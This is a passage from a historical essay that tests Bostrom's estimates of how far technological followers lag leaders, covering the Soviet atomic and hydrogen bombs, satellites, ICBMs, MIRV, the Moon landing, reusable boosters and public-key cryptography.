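The CIA's main mistake was underestimating the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Its analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed too little ore for a large programme. They had better evidence from a source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in East Germany. The plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium was making uranium metal, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of metal a month. But as Steury shows, the analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that the programme was going badly.

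The analysts' forecasting method was quite good, but they did not know how far the Soviets had already got. In June 1947 they guessed that the Soviets had at best reached the stage of the first American reactor, which started up in December 1942. The Americans took 31 months to get from there to the Trinity test. At the same pace, the Soviets could have a bomb in January 1950, which the analysts treated as the worst case. In fact, the Soviet reactor had been running since December 1946. With that starting date, the same calculation gives the summer of 1949.

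### What the monopoly was worth

The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, but it had very few of them. The Department of Energy (1993) gives a stockpile of 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Holloway gives 56 for 1948, and the difference is probably the six weapons the department lists as retired that year. The arsenal grew quickly only towards the end of the monopoly. The United States built 123 weapons in 1949, more than twice as many as in all previous years combined.

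Bostrom discussed two ways the United States might have turned its monopoly into permanent control. The first was to build as many bombs as possible, threaten any country that started a nuclear programme, and destroy its industry if it refused to stop. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who advocated threatening or launching a first strike. The second was the 1946 plan for a United Nations agency. Stalin rejected it because the great powers would have lost their veto on nuclear matters, and the Soviet Union and its allies would have been outnumbered in any vote.

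Bostrom objected to the first course because of its cost, but judging by the stockpile figures, the United States probably could not have taken it for most of the period anyway. Nine or thirteen bombs were too few to threaten a country the size of the Soviet Union very seriously, and the Soviet government knew roughly how few there were, thanks to Fuchs. Bostrom did allow that the United States might not have had a decisive advantage already, but only the ability to build one up. That claim is easier to defend, because an all-out effort would have produced more bombs sooner.

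American leaders discussed the bomb as a "master card" in negotiations over Eastern Europe, but according to the Carnegie Quarterly account they never worked out a clear strategy for winning concessions with it. Stalin did not think war was imminent, since the United States was demobilising and its people were tired of fighting. He expected the Americans to try to intimidate him, so he refused to give way. He blockaded Berlin in 1948, while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. This probably did him some harm, because it pushed the Western countries into forming NATO, but it stopped the United States from getting much diplomatic benefit from its lead.

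Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory concluded that the United States could not have won a war against the Soviet Union in 1953 with its roughly 1,000 fission bombs. The American advantage in numbers also lasted years longer than the monopoly, and around 1954 the Soviet stockpile was still only about a tenth the size of the American one. The 49 months between the two countries' first tests are therefore a poor guide to when either had enough weapons to win a war.

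### Britain, France and China

The next countries took much longer. Ord dates the first British bomb to 1952, the French to 1960 and the Chinese to 1964, lags of about 7, 15 and 19 years. Ignorance of the physics does not explain these lags, since British scientists had been ahead of the Americans in 1941 and had worked at Los Alamos. In 1946 Bethe and Seitz thought that several countries, including France and China, could build a bomb in about five years if they were determined to.

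Most of the later nuclear powers did not start building a bomb for a long time. Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets in 1946, and the British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, which took a little under six years. The French government authorised secret work on a bomb only at the end of 1954, and France then took just over five years. China decided to build one in early 1955 and took nearly ten years, with far less industry to build on and without Soviet technical help for the last part of the work. France lagged mostly because it started late, while China also took longer once it had started. Gordin notes that no later country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, although all of them knew that it was possible.

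### Where the 49 months went

The Soviet lag of 49 months can be divided in the same way. The American crash programme ran for 34 months, from September 1942 to July 1945. The Soviet one started 35 months later and ran for 48. The late start therefore accounts for 35 months of the lag and slower work for the other 14. This split is rough, because both countries did useful research before their crash programmes began.

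Nearly all of the Soviet programme's extra time came early on, when the Soviets were looking for uranium. The Americans had a reactor running within three months of Groves's appointment, whereas the Soviets needed 16 months from Stalin's decree. From first reactor to first bomb test, the Americans took 31 months and the Soviets 32. The Soviets had a stolen design and a much larger workforce, but they still had to build the plants and get them to produce plutonium, and more information could not have shortened that stage very much.

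Secrecy contributed to the late start. It failed to keep the bomb's design from Moscow, but it let Beria doubt until Hiroshima that the project was real. If he and Stalin had believed their spies in 1943 or 1944, they might have begun looking for uranium before the war ended, though it is doubtful how much they could have spared for the search while fighting Germany.

Their decision mattered so much because the United States had only one serious rival. Germany had dropped out, and no other country had the resources and the motive for a crash programme in 1945. If Stalin had waited as well, the next bomb might have been the British one of October 1952, a lag of about 87 months.

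## The hydrogen bomb, 1952 to 1955

The second lag in Bostrom's table, 36 months, is for the hydrogen bomb. This weapon, also called a fusion or thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission explosion to fuse light atomic nuclei, which can release far more energy. The two governments committed to building one at almost the same time. President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would continue its work on such a bomb, and the Soviet Council of Ministers ordered its own on 26 February, according to *The Race Accelerates* (1996) by German Goncharov, a physicist on the Soviet project. A late start therefore accounts for less than a month of this lag, though it accounts for most of the Soviet lag with the atomic bomb.

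### Mike, the Layer Cake and RDS-37

The physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable American design in early 1951. The first full test, known as Mike, took place on 1 November 1952 and had the force of more than 10 million tons (10 megatons) of TNT. The device weighed about 80 tons with its refrigeration equipment, which made it too heavy to use as a weapon.

The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device on 12 August 1953. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who devised it, named it Sloika after a layered pastry, and English-speaking historians usually call it the Layer Cake. At 400 kilotons, it was much weaker than Mike but 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, and an aircraft could carry it. On 22 November 1955 a Soviet aircraft dropped RDS-37, which used the same principle as Teller and Ulam's design. It released 1.6 megatons, after its makers had halved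 its power to protect the local population.

The Layer Cake came nine months after Mike, and RDS-37 came 36 months after Mike. Those who count the Layer Cake as a hydrogen bomb point out that about a fifth of its energy came from fusion and that it was a usable weapon. American experts usually don't count it as one because its power had a practical limit, while Teller and Ulam's design had almost none.

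Bostrom used the later date for a different reason. He counted a bomb as a "true" fusion bomb only if it got most of its power from fusion. But Wellerstein and Geist (2017) point out in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that Mike got about the same share of its energy from fusion as the Layer Cake did, so it fails that test too. By Bostrom's criterion, the American date should also be later than 1952.

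His 1953 date has the opposite problem. It counts any fusion reactions, and the Americans had already produced some in May 1951, in a test called George. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) quotes a physicist who compared George to lighting a match with a blast furnace, because everyone knew it would work. The Layer Cake test came 27 months after George.

One could also count from the Castle series in the spring of 1954, when the United States first tested hydrogen bombs that an aircraft could carry. The *Castle Series Fact Sheet* lists six explosions, beginning with the 15-megaton Bravo test on 1 March. Bravo came 20 months before RDS-37 but six months after the Layer Cake. The table gives the main possibilities, in completed months.

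| Achievement | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fusion reactions in a test | May 1951 | August 1953 | 27 months behind |
| A large thermonuclear explosion | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months behind |
| Teller and Ulam's principle | November 1952 | November 1955 | 36 months behind |
| The same principle in a deliverable bomb | March 1954 | November 1955 | 20 months behind |
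| Any deliverable thermonuclear bomb | March 1954 | August 1953 | 6 months ahead |
| A thermonuclear bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | November 1955 | 6 months ahead |

### Who wanted which definition

Historians agree on these dates, but counts of the lag differ because the two countries did not build the same things in the same order. Teller had thought of something like the Layer Cake in 1946, but the Americans decided that it would be worth building only if it reached a megaton, and it probably could not. They tested a very powerful fission bomb in 1952 instead. The Soviets finished a similar fission bomb in the first half of 1953 but never tested it.

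The Soviet plan of February 1950 set June 1952 for the first test of the Layer Cake. The work fell behind, and in December 1951 the government moved the date to March 1953. If the designers had met the original date, they would have tested their device more than four months before Mike, and Box 5 might list the Soviet Union as the leader.

Politics also affected what people called a hydrogen bomb. Four days before the Layer Cake test, the Soviet premier, Georgi Malenkov, announced that the United States had no monopoly on the weapon. In Washington, a Soviet lead would have helped those who accused J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, of delaying American work. The government gave debris from the test to a panel under Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. According to the Nuclear Museum, the panel found that fusion had supplied no more than 20%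 of the power. History News Network's *A Hydrogen Bomb by Any Other Name* recounts that the panel also objected to the Soviet name for the device. But J. Carson Mark, another Los Alamos weapons designer, later said he saw no reason not to call it a hydrogen bomb.

A lag therefore means little until people agree on what the second project has to match. Counting to 1955 shows when the Soviet Union could build bombs of almost any size. But the resulting 36 months is a badly misleading measure of how long the United States had a usable kind of weapon that its rival lacked, because the Soviets tested a deliverable thermonuclear bomb before the Americans did. Bostrom was interested in leads that might let one side dominate the other, which is closer to the question of who had a usable weapon. Using 9 months instead of 36 would by itself cut the median of his six lags from 20 months to six and a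 half.

### What Fuchs gave away

The lag also depends on how the Soviet designers reached Teller and Ulam's principle. The three main explanations are that a spy gave it to them, that they worked it out from fallout from American tests, and that they discovered it themselves.

Klaus Fuchs, the spy who had passed on the plutonium bomb design, also attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946, and left that summer. On 13 March 1948 he gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of the American work, and Stalin had a translation by 20 April. Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, writes that this led the Soviet government to order a serious study that June and to bring in the group that included Sakharov. The order only asked scientists to find out whether such a bomb was feasible, and the decision to build one came after Truman's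 announcement. Gorelik (2020), in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, nevertheless dates the Soviet crash programme from the June order, well before Truman's.

Bethe and Teller were already arguing about the value of Fuchs's information in 1952. Bethe wrote that American calculations in 1950 had shown every important point of the 1946 plan to be wrong. He thought the Soviets would have wasted much effort if they had followed it. He considered the 1951 breakthrough largely accidental, and thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviet project had taken a similar course. Teller replied that the breakthrough only slightly modified ideas from 1946, which Fuchs had heard.

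Soviet documents, which began to come out in the 1990s, partly support both men. Teller was right that Fuchs knew something important. De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, recalls former Soviet intelligence chief Vladimir Barkovsky telling a 1996 conference that Fuchs had supplied one of the main ideas behind the later design. But according to Goncharov, the Soviet designers treated that part of Fuchs's plan as a backup and never analysed it.

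Secrecy made it harder for Soviet physicists to see the value of the intelligence. In 1949 Soviet officials refused to show the intelligence papers to Igor Tamm, the head of Sakharov's group, because they did not want "extra" people to know about them. They sent him some measurements from the papers without naming the source, twelve days after an American journal had published similar ones. Tamm got access to the 1948 material in 1950, but Gorelik says Sakharov never knew what Fuchs had sent.

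Bethe was right that the main design of 1946 was a dead end. The Americans realised this in 1950, but the Soviets kept working on their version until December 1953. Goncharov calls the decision to abandon it the turning point in their search for a better one. Fuchs's information therefore probably sped up the start of the Soviet programme, but then led some of its best physicists to spend years on the wrong design.

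Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claimed in a book about the spread of nuclear weapons that a second spy, whom they did not name, supplied what Fuchs could not. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reported that historians found the case sketchy but worth investigating. Wellerstein and Geist found nothing in the Soviet documents to support it. Even after designing RDS-37, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way, which would be odd if they had copied one. Wellerstein and Geist add that if spies had supplied the idea, the security services would have had good reason to say so, since it would have discredited Sakharov, who later became the country's best-known dissident.

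### A secret in the fallout

Hirsch and Mathews thought the Americans might have given the secret away themselves by testing Mike in the open air. Radioactive debris contains traces of the conditions inside an explosion, and Bethe told them that good scientists could have used it to work out the essential point. He thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to study the debris and build a bomb. Oppenheimer and the science administrator Vannevar Bush had worried about this before the test, and Bush had urged the Secretary of State to postpone it.

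This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Bethe said he could not prove it, and Hirsch and Mathews acknowledged that nobody knew whether the Soviets had used the debris. The documents Goncharov describes make the explanation look unlikely. In November 1953, a year after Mike, the Soviet government ordered a larger version of the Layer Cake. In January 1954, Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich wrote a memo on a new type of bomb, but the memo still lacked the crucial idea. The Soviets would probably have done neither if they had already found the answer in the fallout.

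Goncharov says the breakthrough came in March and April 1954, after news of Bravo. Mike had not had the same effect. In December 1952, Lavrentii Beria had assumed that the Americans had tested something like the Layer Cake, and told his scientists to speed up work on theirs. By the time of Bravo, the designers had given up on the 1946 plan and were losing confidence in a larger Layer Cake. Bravo convinced them that the Americans had an effective method and that it could not be either of these designs. They then found an effective method by reviewing what they already knew.

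Goncharov worked on RDS-37, so he may favour an account that credits its designers. He also found no document from those two months that shows who had the idea first. But he readily describes what the Soviets got from spies, and Wellerstein and Geist reached a similar conclusion from a later set of documents. The evidence best supports an independent Soviet discovery, helped by American tests that showed such a bomb could be built, just as Hiroshima had helped the earlier atomic programme.

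Arnold Kramish, who had worked on intelligence about the Soviet programme, claimed that information also went from the Soviets to the Americans. He told De Geer that he gave Ulam a report on Soviet experiments shortly before the American breakthrough, and he believed the report had prompted Ulam's idea. This is one man's recollection, and De Geer offers no document to confirm it.

If Goncharov's dates are right, almost all of the Soviets' 36-month lag built up before they had the idea. Teller and Ulam wrote their joint report in March 1951, and the Americans tested Mike 20 months later. The Soviets also took about 20 months from their discovery to RDS-37, helped by materials and calculations they already had from the Layer Cake. A clear explanation of the idea in 1951 might therefore have saved them most of three years, whereas a stolen design for the atomic bomb could not have spared them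 the work of finding uranium and building reactors.

The lag looks rather accidental. Both countries had the main ingredients of the design by 1948, but neither put them together for years. De Geer blames the delay on Teller's attachment to his original plan and Sakharov's attachment to the Layer Cake. If either man had changed his mind sooner, the gap could easily have been several years longer or have disappeared.

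### China passes France

Three more countries tested hydrogen bombs over the next thirteen years. The table uses Bostrom's dates, with both possible dates for the Soviet Union.

| Country | Fission bomb | Fusion bomb | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 or 1955 | 4 or 6 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | Under 3 |
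| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |

Fallout does seem to have helped Britain. The Americans regularly gave British scientists debris from Soviet tests because they wanted a second opinion. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that, in 1960, the British told him they had got the key idea from debris from the 1955 test. He thought the British had then taken about as long as the Soviets took after Mike, but judging by the dates, they took little more than two years.

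France got no debris from the Americans and, according to Bethe, collected its own less effectively, from the ground. That may help explain why France took so long, but Bethe called China's speed a puzzle. China had been four years behind France with the fission bomb but was a year ahead with the fusion bomb. A forecast based on the first gap would have put China's fusion bomb four years after France's, in about 1972 rather than 1967.

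## Satellites, missiles and human spaceflight

The other four races in Box 5 were for the first satellite, the first person in space, the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and the multiple-warhead missile (MIRV). All four depended on long-range rockets, and each country used the same few rockets for the first three, so the cases are not fully separate.

The United States and the Soviet Union both started from the German V-2 missile of the Second World War. Wernher von Braun, who had led its development, went to work for the US Army and built the Redstone missile. One version of the Redstone launched the first American satellite and another carried the first American into space. The Atlas was the first American ICBM and later put the first American into orbit. In the Soviet Union, Sergei Korolev's design bureau built a single rocket, the R-7, which was the country's first ICBM and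 launched its first satellite and, with an extra stage, its first cosmonaut. A year's delay to the R-7 could therefore have changed three of Bostrom's six lags.

The lags also change with the choice of milestone, as the table shows.

| Milestone | First | Next | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 23 days |
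| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |
| ICBM flown over a long range | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| ICBM deployed | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| MIRV deployed | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

### Two announced satellites

Both governments' satellite plans were public. On 29 July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme planned for July 1957 to December 1958. Four days later Leonid Sedov, who chaired a Soviet commission on spaceflight, told journalists in Copenhagen that a Soviet satellite would be possible within two years.

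The American announcement gave Korolev a deadline. He had been trying for years to interest the Soviet leadership in satellites, with little success, according to the historian Asif Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*. On 30 August 1955 he proposed to launch one between April and July 1957. If the Americans kept to their plan to launch during the Geophysical Year, a Soviet satellite launched just before it began would be first.

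Korolev missed that date. His first design was a scientific laboratory weighing more than a ton, and by late 1956 it was well behind schedule. He had also heard that the Americans had tried and failed to launch a satellite from Florida that September. He decided to launch a much simpler satellite, an 83.6-kilogram polished metal ball with two radio transmitters. Then the first three R-7 launches failed. The fourth, on 21 August 1957, flew 6,500 kilometres, and another succeeded on 7 September. Korolev set the satellite launch for 6 October but moved it forward two days because he feared that the Americans would launch theirs to coincide with a conference paper in Washington. The KGB told him the Americans had no such plan. Sputnik went into orbit on 4 October.

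The report about September 1956 was wrong, but von Braun's team had launched a Jupiter-C, a rocket developed from the Redstone, on 20 September. According to Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*, it was almost identical to the rocket that put the first American satellite into orbit 16 months later, and needed only a working fourth stage to reach orbit itself. But the government had chosen a Navy project, Vanguard, for the satellite launch in August 1955. One of von Braun's colleagues later recalled a visitor from Washington ordering him to keep his hands off satellites. The team stored its spare rockets and kept them ready.

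NASA's *Story of Explorer 1* quotes Eberhard Rees, another member of the team, as saying they could have beaten the Soviets by "half a year or so". Rees was hardly neutral, but Siddiqi also thinks the United States could have launched a satellite by early 1957 without the institutional and political obstacles. Which country led, and by how long, therefore depended on an American decision about which service should build the rocket.

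On the evening of the Sputnik launch, von Braun told the incoming Secretary of Defense that he could put up a satellite within 60 days of getting permission. His commanding general raised the estimate to 90 days. According to NASA's chronology of the period, the Defense Department authorised the Army satellite on 8 November as a backup to Vanguard. Vanguard's launch failed on 6 December, and the Army's Explorer 1 reached orbit on 31 January 1958. The US lag behind Sputnik was 119 days, of which the Army spent 35 waiting for permission and 84 preparing the launch. Without the Army's stored rockets, the lag would have been about five and a half months, since Vanguard first succeeded in March.

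The four months were therefore the time the Americans took to approve and prepare a rocket they had flown 16 months earlier. They copied nothing from Sputnik, so the satellite race is poor evidence of how fast a follower can imitate a leader, although it does show that two parallel projects can finish close together. By Bostrom's dates, France was the third country to launch a satellite, in 1965, eight years after Sputnik.

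The lag was also longer when measured by satellite weight. Explorer 1 weighed about 14 kilograms, a sixth as much as Sputnik. In May 1958 Korolev launched his delayed laboratory as Sputnik III, which weighed more than 1,300 kilograms. The R-7 could lift so much because its designers had built it to carry a very heavy nuclear warhead.

### From three weeks to 42 years

Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth once on 12 April 1961. Alan Shepard followed him into space on 5 May, but his Redstone rocket was not powerful enough to reach orbit, and he came down in the Atlantic after 15 minutes. John Glenn became the first American in orbit on 20 February 1962, circling the Earth three times. By then a second cosmonaut, Gherman Titov, had spent a whole day in orbit.

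Bostrom counted a lag of 1 month, which matches Shepard's flight. That choice is defensible because Shepard did reach space, but he did not orbit the Earth as Gagarin had. An orbiting spacecraft has to travel several times as fast as Shepard's did and survive a much hotter return. The 10 months to Glenn's flight therefore seem a better measure of how long the United States took to match what Gagarin had done.

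The order of the first two human spaceflights was partly due to chance. In January 1961 a Redstone carrying a chimpanzee flew faster and further than planned, so von Braun's team insisted on another test with no one aboard, which flew on 24 March. If Shepard had been on that flight, he would have been the first person in space by 19 days, though Gagarin would still have been the first in orbit.

China became the third country to launch its own astronaut when it sent up Yang Liwei in October 2003, 42 years after Gagarin. Most of that lag came before China seriously tried. In 1992 its government approved the programme that eventually succeeded, having dropped an earlier one in the 1970s, and the launch came 11 years later. France had lagged with the atomic bomb for much the same reason. A country that wants a technology less, or has less money for it, starts later, so the date it finishes is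 weak evidence of how hard the work is to repeat.

### The first intercontinental missile

Bostrom ranked the United States first to the ICBM because he counted deployed missiles. But the Soviet R-7 flew 6,500 kilometres 15 months before the American Atlas first flew its full range in November 1958.

The Americans were 15 months behind the Soviets in testing but overtook them in deployment. The US Air Force declared the Atlas operational in September 1959, a little over nine months after its full-range flight. The Soviet armed forces formally accepted the R-7 in January 1960, 29 months after its first successful flight. The gap between these two dates fits Bostrom's lag of 4 months.

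One reason was that the R-7 was a much better space rocket than weapon. It was huge, it needed an elaborate launch site, and crews could not keep it fuelled and ready. The military history site Weapons and Warfare calls it "totally impractical" as an ICBM and reports that the Soviet Union deployed only four, at Plesetsk in northern Russia. An American intelligence estimate published by the State Department also gives four launchers at a single complex. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader at the time, later admitted that the R-7 had been only a symbolic threat to the United States. The standard Soviet ICBM for much of the 1960s was the R-16.

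The choice of milestone noticeably changes Bostrom's list. If one counts a person in orbit instead of a person in space, and the first long-range flight of an ICBM instead of its deployment, the six lags become 4, 10, 15, 36, 49 and 60 months, and the median rises from 20 months to about 25. The gap in the middle of the original list also largely disappears.

### The missile gap

After the early R-7 flights, American officials worried that if the Soviet Union was more than a year ahead in testing, it might soon have far more missiles than the United States. A committee advising President Eisenhower warned him of the danger in November 1957, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 election.

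The forecasts were far too high. The Air Force's intelligence chief expected the Soviet Union to have 50 ICBMs by mid-1960. The official national estimate at the end of 1959 was 35 on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. The Soviets had the four at Plesetsk and a few launchers at their test range. In April 1960 a small group of analysts from several agencies reported that the test range was the only operational site they could find, but the high forecasts remained in place until September 1961, when a new estimate reduced the number to between 10 and 25. Weapons and Warfare notes that this was still an exaggeration.

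CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that analysts arrived at the gap by comparing the number of missiles the United States planned to have with estimates of how many the Soviet Union would have, which the agency calls reasonable but mistaken. They knew what Soviet factories might produce but had very little evidence of what the government had ordered. In an old briefing in CIA's *HISTORY OF THE 'MISSILE GAP'*, the agency admitted that it did not know exactly how many ICBMs the Soviets already had, let alone how many they would have by 1963. A 1968 CIA paper in the same file argued that the agency's estimates had contributed to the crisis but not caused it. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so, but politicians and the armed services also had reasons to talk about a gap.

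Better photographs settled the question by showing how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Bird (2013), in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, gives most of the credit to the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites, which could photograph places where the CIA had no agents. Corona was launched on rockets derived from military missiles.

The CIA had made the opposite mistake about the atomic bomb, which it expected years too late. This time it credited the Soviets with a large force that they had not built. Both times analysts had to guess at a secret programme from a few visible signs, and the successful flight in 1957 was a bad guide to deployment. The mistake also contributed to the American missile build-up by raising fears of a Soviet lead. By mid-1964 the United States had more than twice the 205 to 235 ICBM launchers that its analysts then credited to the Soviet Union.

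### Five years ahead with MIRV

The longest lag in Box 5 began in June 1970, when the United States put its first Minuteman III missiles into service. Each carried three warheads on a small manoeuvring stage called a bus. After the main rocket burned out, the bus adjusted its direction and speed before releasing each warhead, so that each fell on its own target. The Soviet Union deployed comparable missiles in 1975, about five years later. The lag is about the same when measured by first flight tests, which took place in 1968 in the United States and 1973 in the Soviet Union, so this figure is the most reliable of those for the four rocket races.

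The Soviets had been building powerful missiles for more than a decade, but MIRV also needed light warheads, very accurate guidance and a computer small enough to fly on the bus. The United States was well ahead in electronics, and its engineers had practised on upper stages that released several satellites into different orbits.

The two sides also had different priorities. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had limited the Minuteman force to 1,000 missiles, and MIRV allowed more warheads without more missiles. It would also help overwhelm the defences the Soviets were building around Moscow. The Soviet Union still had far fewer missiles, and spent those years catching up by building single-warhead ones. Part of the five-year lag therefore arose because the Soviets did things in a different order, as with the hydrogen bomb. It is hard to tell how much,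 because they would have needed better electronics in any case.

For a while, some American officials thought the lag might be close to zero. In 1968 the Soviets began testing a version of their largest missile, the SS-9, with three warheads. Melvin Laird, who became defence secretary the next year, argued that the warheads fell in a pattern matching the layout of Minuteman silos, which would make the system nearly as useful as MIRV. CIA analysts doubted that the Soviets could aim the warheads separately, and later evidence supported the analysts.

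The lead gave the United States many more warheads. By 1975 it had 550 Minuteman IIIs carrying three warheads each, or 1,650 in total, and its submarines had begun to carry a missile with about ten. The lead also helped in negotiations. The 1972 arms agreement left the Soviet Union with roughly 1,600 ICBM launchers and the United States with 1,054. The United States could accept having fewer launchers partly because the agreement did not limit warheads, where it was ahead.

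But the American lead in MIRV did not come close to giving the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The Soviets had more than enough missiles, on land and at sea, to retaliate after any attack. Once they had MIRV too, their larger missiles could carry more warheads than the Minuteman, and by the late 1970s American planners feared that these warheads could destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos. The best time to negotiate a ban had been before the Soviets tested MIRV, when the United States was ahead and had least reason to want one. Henry Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the implications in 1969 and 1970, when he was national security adviser.

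A five-year lead would be long enough for most of Bostrom's medium takeoffs to finish. But in this race, the United States gained only a few years' growth in one kind of weapon, and the Soviet Union already had enough of another kind to deter it.

### The Moon

Bostrom chose technologies that the superpowers thought important for their "military or symbolic significance". The crewed Moon landing fits that description at least as well as putting a person in space does, but he left it out without explaining why. In an endnote elsewhere in the same chapter, he points out how much Cold War rivalry helped the Apollo programme.

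Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, less than three weeks after Shepard's flight. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, and ten more Americans followed by the end of 1972. No other country had landed a person on the Moon by December 2026, more than 57 years after the first landing. China hopes to do so by 2030.

The Soviet government approved its own Moon landing program in 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech. Korolev died in January 1966, and the N1 rocket his bureau had designed failed in all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. The government stopped the work in 1974. By then a Soviet landing would have been very expensive and proved little, because the main benefit had been in getting there first.

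The earlier races were a poor guide to the lag in crewed Moon landings, and so were the uncrewed landings there. A Soviet spacecraft made the first uncrewed soft landing in February 1966, and an American one followed in June, just under four months later. The two countries were also racing to land a person on the Moon that decade, but the lag in that race is at least 57 years.

### Boosters that land

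The other missing case is the reusable booster. A booster is the large first stage of an orbital rocket, and most rockets drop it into the sea after a few minutes. The American company SpaceX flew one back and landed it upright in December 2015, and it launched a used one in March 2017. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, before either flight, so this race is a useful test of his range on new evidence.

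As with the fusion bomb, who led in reusable boosters depends on the definition. The New Indian Express' *China achieves first controlled recovery of reusable rocket booster after SpaceX* (2026) counts in the usual way, placing China's first success after SpaceX's. SpaceX was the first to land a booster under its own power after an orbital launch, but NASA began recovering the Space Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, which parachuted into the ocean, in 1981 and reused many of their parts.

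| Project | First recovery | Time after SpaceX's first recovery | First reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Falcon 9 | December 2015 | | March 2017 |
| Blue Origin, New Glenn | November 2025 | Nearly 10 years | April 2026 |
| Chinese state programme, Long March 10B | July 2026 | 10 and a half years | None by early December 2026 |
| LandSpace, Zhuque-3 | August 2026 | Over 10 and a half years | None by early December 2026 |

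The nearest follower was another American company, Blue Origin. It recovered its first New Glenn booster on 13 November 2025, by which time SpaceX had made 532 successful landings, according to the Spanish blogger Wicho (2025) in *Blue Origin consigue recuperar la primera etapa de su cohete New Glenn*. On 19 April 2026 Blue Origin reflew a recovered booster and landed it again, about nine years after SpaceX first reused one. The satellite on that flight did not reach its intended orbit (Wicho, 2026, *Falla el tercer lanzamiento de un New Glenn de Blue Origin*).

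On 28 May an explosion during an engine test destroyed a Blue Origin New Glenn rocket and damaged the company's only working launch pad, according to Tech Times' *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026* (2026). The company hoped to fly again by the end of the year, but by November it was aiming for January 2027, EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026) reported. Blue Origin had matched SpaceX in recovering and reusing a booster, but it had reused one only once and could not currently launch.

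China recovered two boosters by different methods within six weeks. On 10 July 2026, a platform at sea caught the first stage of a Long March 10B in a net on the rocket's first flight. On 19 August, the private company LandSpace landed the first stage of a Zhuque-3 on legs about 390 kilometres from its launch site, according to *China becomes first to recover orbital rockets using two methods* (2026). *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch for 1st time* (Wall, 2026) reported in July that China planned to fly the Long March booster again by the end of the year. Neither booster had flown again by 6 December, but LandSpace had finished ground tests of all nine engines from its booster, according to Nexithon Technologies' *China Recovered Two Rockets in 40 Days* (2026).

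SpaceX showed its rocket landings live on the internet, so its rivals could see that the method worked. Seeing that an atomic bomb was possible had helped Stalin decide to build one, and the Soviet Union had its bomb four years later. SpaceX's nearest follower took nearly ten years to match it. Established launch companies doubted for years that reusing rockets would be profitable, and a follower usually had to design a new rocket before it could try to land one.

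### The median with two more races

The lag in completed months is 118 for recovering a booster and at least 688, and still growing, for the Moon landing. Adding both cases brings the median of the eight lags to 42.5 months, about twice Bostrom's 20. Adding only the Moon landing, which he could have included in 2014, would have raised it to 36. Both medians still fit "a few months to a few years", but the two added lags are longer than that.

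The problem comes partly from which races get on the list. A race has an exact lag only if somebody finishes second, so the easiest races to include are those in which the follower kept going and succeeded. A forecaster who leaves out the races in which the follower quit or failed will expect followers to catch up sooner than they often do.

The Moon landing deserves less weight as a guide to AI. The Soviet Union gave up because there was little point in coming second, whereas a highly capable AI would be worth having even if someone else already had one. Reusable boosters are harder to discount, because they were valuable to whoever came second and the leader demonstrated them in public, yet well-funded rivals still took about a decade to build their own.

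## Public-key cryptography, discovered in secret and then in public

The bomb and rocket races all required mines, factories or launch sites, which followers spent much of their time building. Public-key cryptography, Bostrom's example of a mathematical invention, required none of these. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, discovered it before American academics did, but Bostrom did not calculate the lag.

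### A secret agreed over an open line

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met agree on a secret even while an eavesdropper hears every word. *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (Hellman, 2002) compares this to calling out instructions to a stranger across a crowded room, after which the two can hold a conversation nobody else understands. The method relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to undo. Multiplying 15,107 by 34,351 takes a few minutes with a pencil, but finding those two numbers from their product, 518,940,557, takes far longer. In one version, the recipient multiplies two enormous prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the primes.

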